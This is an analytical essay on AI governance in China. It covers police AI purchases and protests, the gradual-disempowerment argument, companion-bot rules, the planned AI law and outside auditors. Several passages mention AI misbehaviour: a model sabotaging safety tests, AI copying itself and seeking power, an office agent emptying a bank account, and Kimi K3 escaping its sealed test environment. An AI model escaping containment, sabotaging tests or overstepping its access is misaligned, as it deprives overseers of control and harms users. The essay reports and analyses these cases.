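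A fast-growing city might have more protests and buy more technology without the protests causing the purchases, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that they could predict from the weather. Thunderstorms and low visibility, for example, affect whether people gather. This gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38. But the method splits the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simpler one.

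It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest, since police buy most where unrest is already high. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that normally goes with unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of the technology and not simply from a city being richer or better run.

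Repression also helped the industry. Two years after a firm won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products (48.6 percent) than otherwise expected, some of them for shops and other commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads police to buy AI. In two of the four versions of the test, the result for AI without cameras is significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual standard. News reports miss some protests. The researchers also could not observe why police signed a contract, so they treated purchases after above-average unrest as political. They warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's stability. The study covers older systems, which recognised faces but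 could not read a chat group and pick out its organiser.

Beraja and colleagues measured protests but not how officials treat complaints. In the county experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu, officials replied more often when a request hinted at collective action. Repeating that experiment in counties where police use a lot of AI and counties where they use little would show whether such hints become less effective when police feel safer. If they do, people who only file complaints would be affected too.

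### If rulers need citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because these institutions need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. People can bargain by withholding their work. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, people lose this bargaining power, which could happen even if no AI ever disobeyed anyone.

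In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare governments and companies that earn their income from AI to governments that live on oil revenue. A government with oil revenue does not need productive citizens to pay its bills, so it has less reason to educate them, and ordinary people in many such countries fare worse than those in countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect AI income to create the same incentive on a larger scale.

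Meituan needed millions of delivery riders, so strikes, resignations and competition from JD.com all gave it reasons to treat them better. It would not have those reasons if robots made the deliveries. Singapore's residents could limit police use of TraceTogether because the system depended on them carrying it. China's leaders may also tolerate some lawsuits and reporting because they need to know what local officials are doing. If a model could find misconduct in every county's files, they would depend less on complaints.

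There are several objections to this argument:

- Oil does not always have these effects. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kuwait's rulers spend heavily on citizens who pay no income tax, though those citizens have limited power to remove them. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.
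- Progress in AI might not continue smoothly while everything else decays. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios on these grounds, pointing out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Building better AI takes chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society in serious trouble might struggle to supply them.
- Many successful challengers had little economic power to begin with. Gu and Li won because a court applied a rule against a property manager, and nobody needed their labour. That rule would still exist if robots did most of the work.

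The last objection is the most relevant to China, but it has limits. The leadership has reason to enforce rules like Gu's because it wants public support, and in Jia's account it wants that support because ruling by force is too great a burden. The *AI-tocracy* results suggest that this burden is shrinking. Citizens could then keep their rights on paper while officials have less and less reason to enforce them. This would probably happen slowly and be hard to distinguish from ordinary neglect.

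### More users, more complaints

The opposite prediction is that AI will create so many grievances that officials have to respond. Companion chatbots are an early example. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, which found that over 60 percent had used AI and more than 20 percent wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Concern about emotional dependency led to calls for regulation, and on 15 July 2026 the CAC and four other bodies brought in rules that require platforms to remind users to take a break after two hours and to step in when someone is in severe distress. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes further limits for children.

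Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's biggest AI services, announced around the same time that they were suspending their agent features. So public concern seems to have contributed to general rules in this area, though it is hard to say how much, since officials had their own worries about children withdrawing from society. The rules exclude customer service, work assistance, education and research, so they would not help someone whose office agent had emptied a bank account.

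AI could also make it cheaper to complain. If Gu had used a chatbot instead of a lawyer, he could have risked only 75 yuan in court fees. Even if the chatbot's mistakes had cut his chance of winning from 90 percent to 70, his expected loss would have been about 23 yuan instead of about 630. Many more residents might sue if they expected to lose so little.

Using AI to draft complaints would mostly help people who already have evidence and a defendant. It would do little for someone who only suspects a police search. Chinese chatbots must also follow content rules that may make them unhelpful to people who want to sue the state. Courts might respond to a surge in AI-written complaints by rejecting more of them at filing.

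### Leaders' own fear of losing control

China's leaders have their own reasons to restrain advanced AI. The Straits Times traces the concern to an AI safety framework, released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, which included the risk that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

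*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published in November in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. *Qiushi*'s website published the passage again eleven days later, so its editors evidently stood by it.

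The essay recommends better tools for spotting risks, early warning, emergency response, red lines and more international cooperation. It also recommends giving industry room to experiment, and it does not call for slower development. Its proposals give no role to courts, journalists or individual complaints. When Anthropic, the American developer, called for slowing down, the *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic.

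Leaders who fear losing control of AI might still close some of the gaps. They could inspect the company whose model sabotages safety tests, which no customer could do, and they could act before anyone was harmed. But this fear gives them no reason to restrain AI that obeys them, such as a police system that follows every order. That system is under human control, but the humans in control are the rulers, and the people it watches have no more say than before.

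### The planned AI law

A general AI law could give outsiders some of what they lack, such as access to records or a presumption of fault when an agent causes harm, but China does not have one yet. In its plan for the year, published on 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The legislature's Standing Committee was more cautious in the plan it published the same day. According to *Legal Daily*'s *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), that plan listed AI among the subjects for research and drafting, with a review to follow if circumstances allowed.

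Officials have since repeated the promise. In July a spokesman for the state planning agency said the agency would speed up work on the AI law while balancing development and safety. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin. Neither official gave a date for the law.

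*Legal Daily* asked two scholars what the law should contain. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would put encouraging innovation first, but over the next three to five years he also wants clearer liability for developers, providers and users, and better remedies for people they harm. He would also move the existing rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry regulations into higher-ranking law. Dai Xin of Peking University thinks the law should mainly settle who decides what, and by which procedures. Such procedures could matter a good deal for a ministry's internal model if they covered the state's own systems, but neither scholar said they should.

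Public comment on a draft would give citizens a chance to ask for more, though earlier consultations have had mixed results. After a month of comments on the 2023 generative AI measures, the CAC softened a duty to guarantee the accuracy of training data and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. The 2025 facial recognition rules also came out weaker than their draft. The online identity scheme kept its design but gained clearer promises that people could opt out. It is unclear whose comments led to any of these changes, but companies seem to have gained more than individuals.

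### What elections, courts and a free press add

Democracies have not solved these problems either. A model that a company uses only internally is almost as hard for outsiders to see in California as in Beijing, and its possible victims are just as hard to identify. California's legislature passed a safety bill for the largest models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. President Trump dismissed warnings from AI researchers in September 2026.

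Independent courts help most with establishing the cause of a harm, because they can order companies to disclose records. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A Chinese judge is unlikely to order a leading AI company to disclose records on that scale to a private critic.

A free press helps people notice the harm. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition within days. Chinese magazines have published equally damaging exposés of companies, including *Renwu*'s on the delivery platforms, but only when officials tolerate them. Chinese media have reported alarming news from abroad quite freely. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) reported at length that,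 according to OpenAI's chief scientist, no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. An equally frank article about a model in a Chinese ministry would be a much better test of how freely Chinese media can report on AI.

Elections matter most for AI that the state itself uses. Voters rarely punish a government over surveillance, because they are weighing many other issues when they vote. But a government that might lose has to consider how the next government would use the same tools, so even its own supporters have a reason to want limits.

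### What could substitute

**Expert advice.** Experts can warn about harm before anyone suffers it. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published a dialogue on superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a scientist who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Experts also commented on the 2026 opinions on AI disputes, when the public could not. But their influence lasts only as long as officials want to hear from them. Lao Dongyan, also an expert, disappeared from social media after criticising the state's own systems.

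**Insiders' reports.** Staff are often the only people who can see what an internal model does. *Renwu* could describe how delivery deadlines had shrunk because a former station manager told it. An engineer at an AI company could also talk to a journalist, or report to the CAC. An engineer in a police ministry who did so would risk prosecution for leaking state secrets. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which would reduce the need for employees to take that risk. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed anything similar.

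Foreign governments can act without a Chinese plaintiff, and American scrutiny got Alibaba to remove ethnic labels from its software. Governments have the strongest interest in dangers that cross borders. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection from Xiao, Sun and colleagues, includes an essay arguing that AI safety is an area where cooperation between the two countries still matters. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail, jacquesthibs notes. Neither foreign pressure nor cooperation of this kind would help a Chinese citizen with a complaint about the police.

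Technical auditors can examine a system directly, before it causes harm. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the developer chooses and pays the assessor and can decide not to commission one at all. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of the sealed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute could publicise the problem without asking a Chinese court, newspaper or regulator. Auditors would still need the owner's permission to test a police system or a laboratory's unreleased model.
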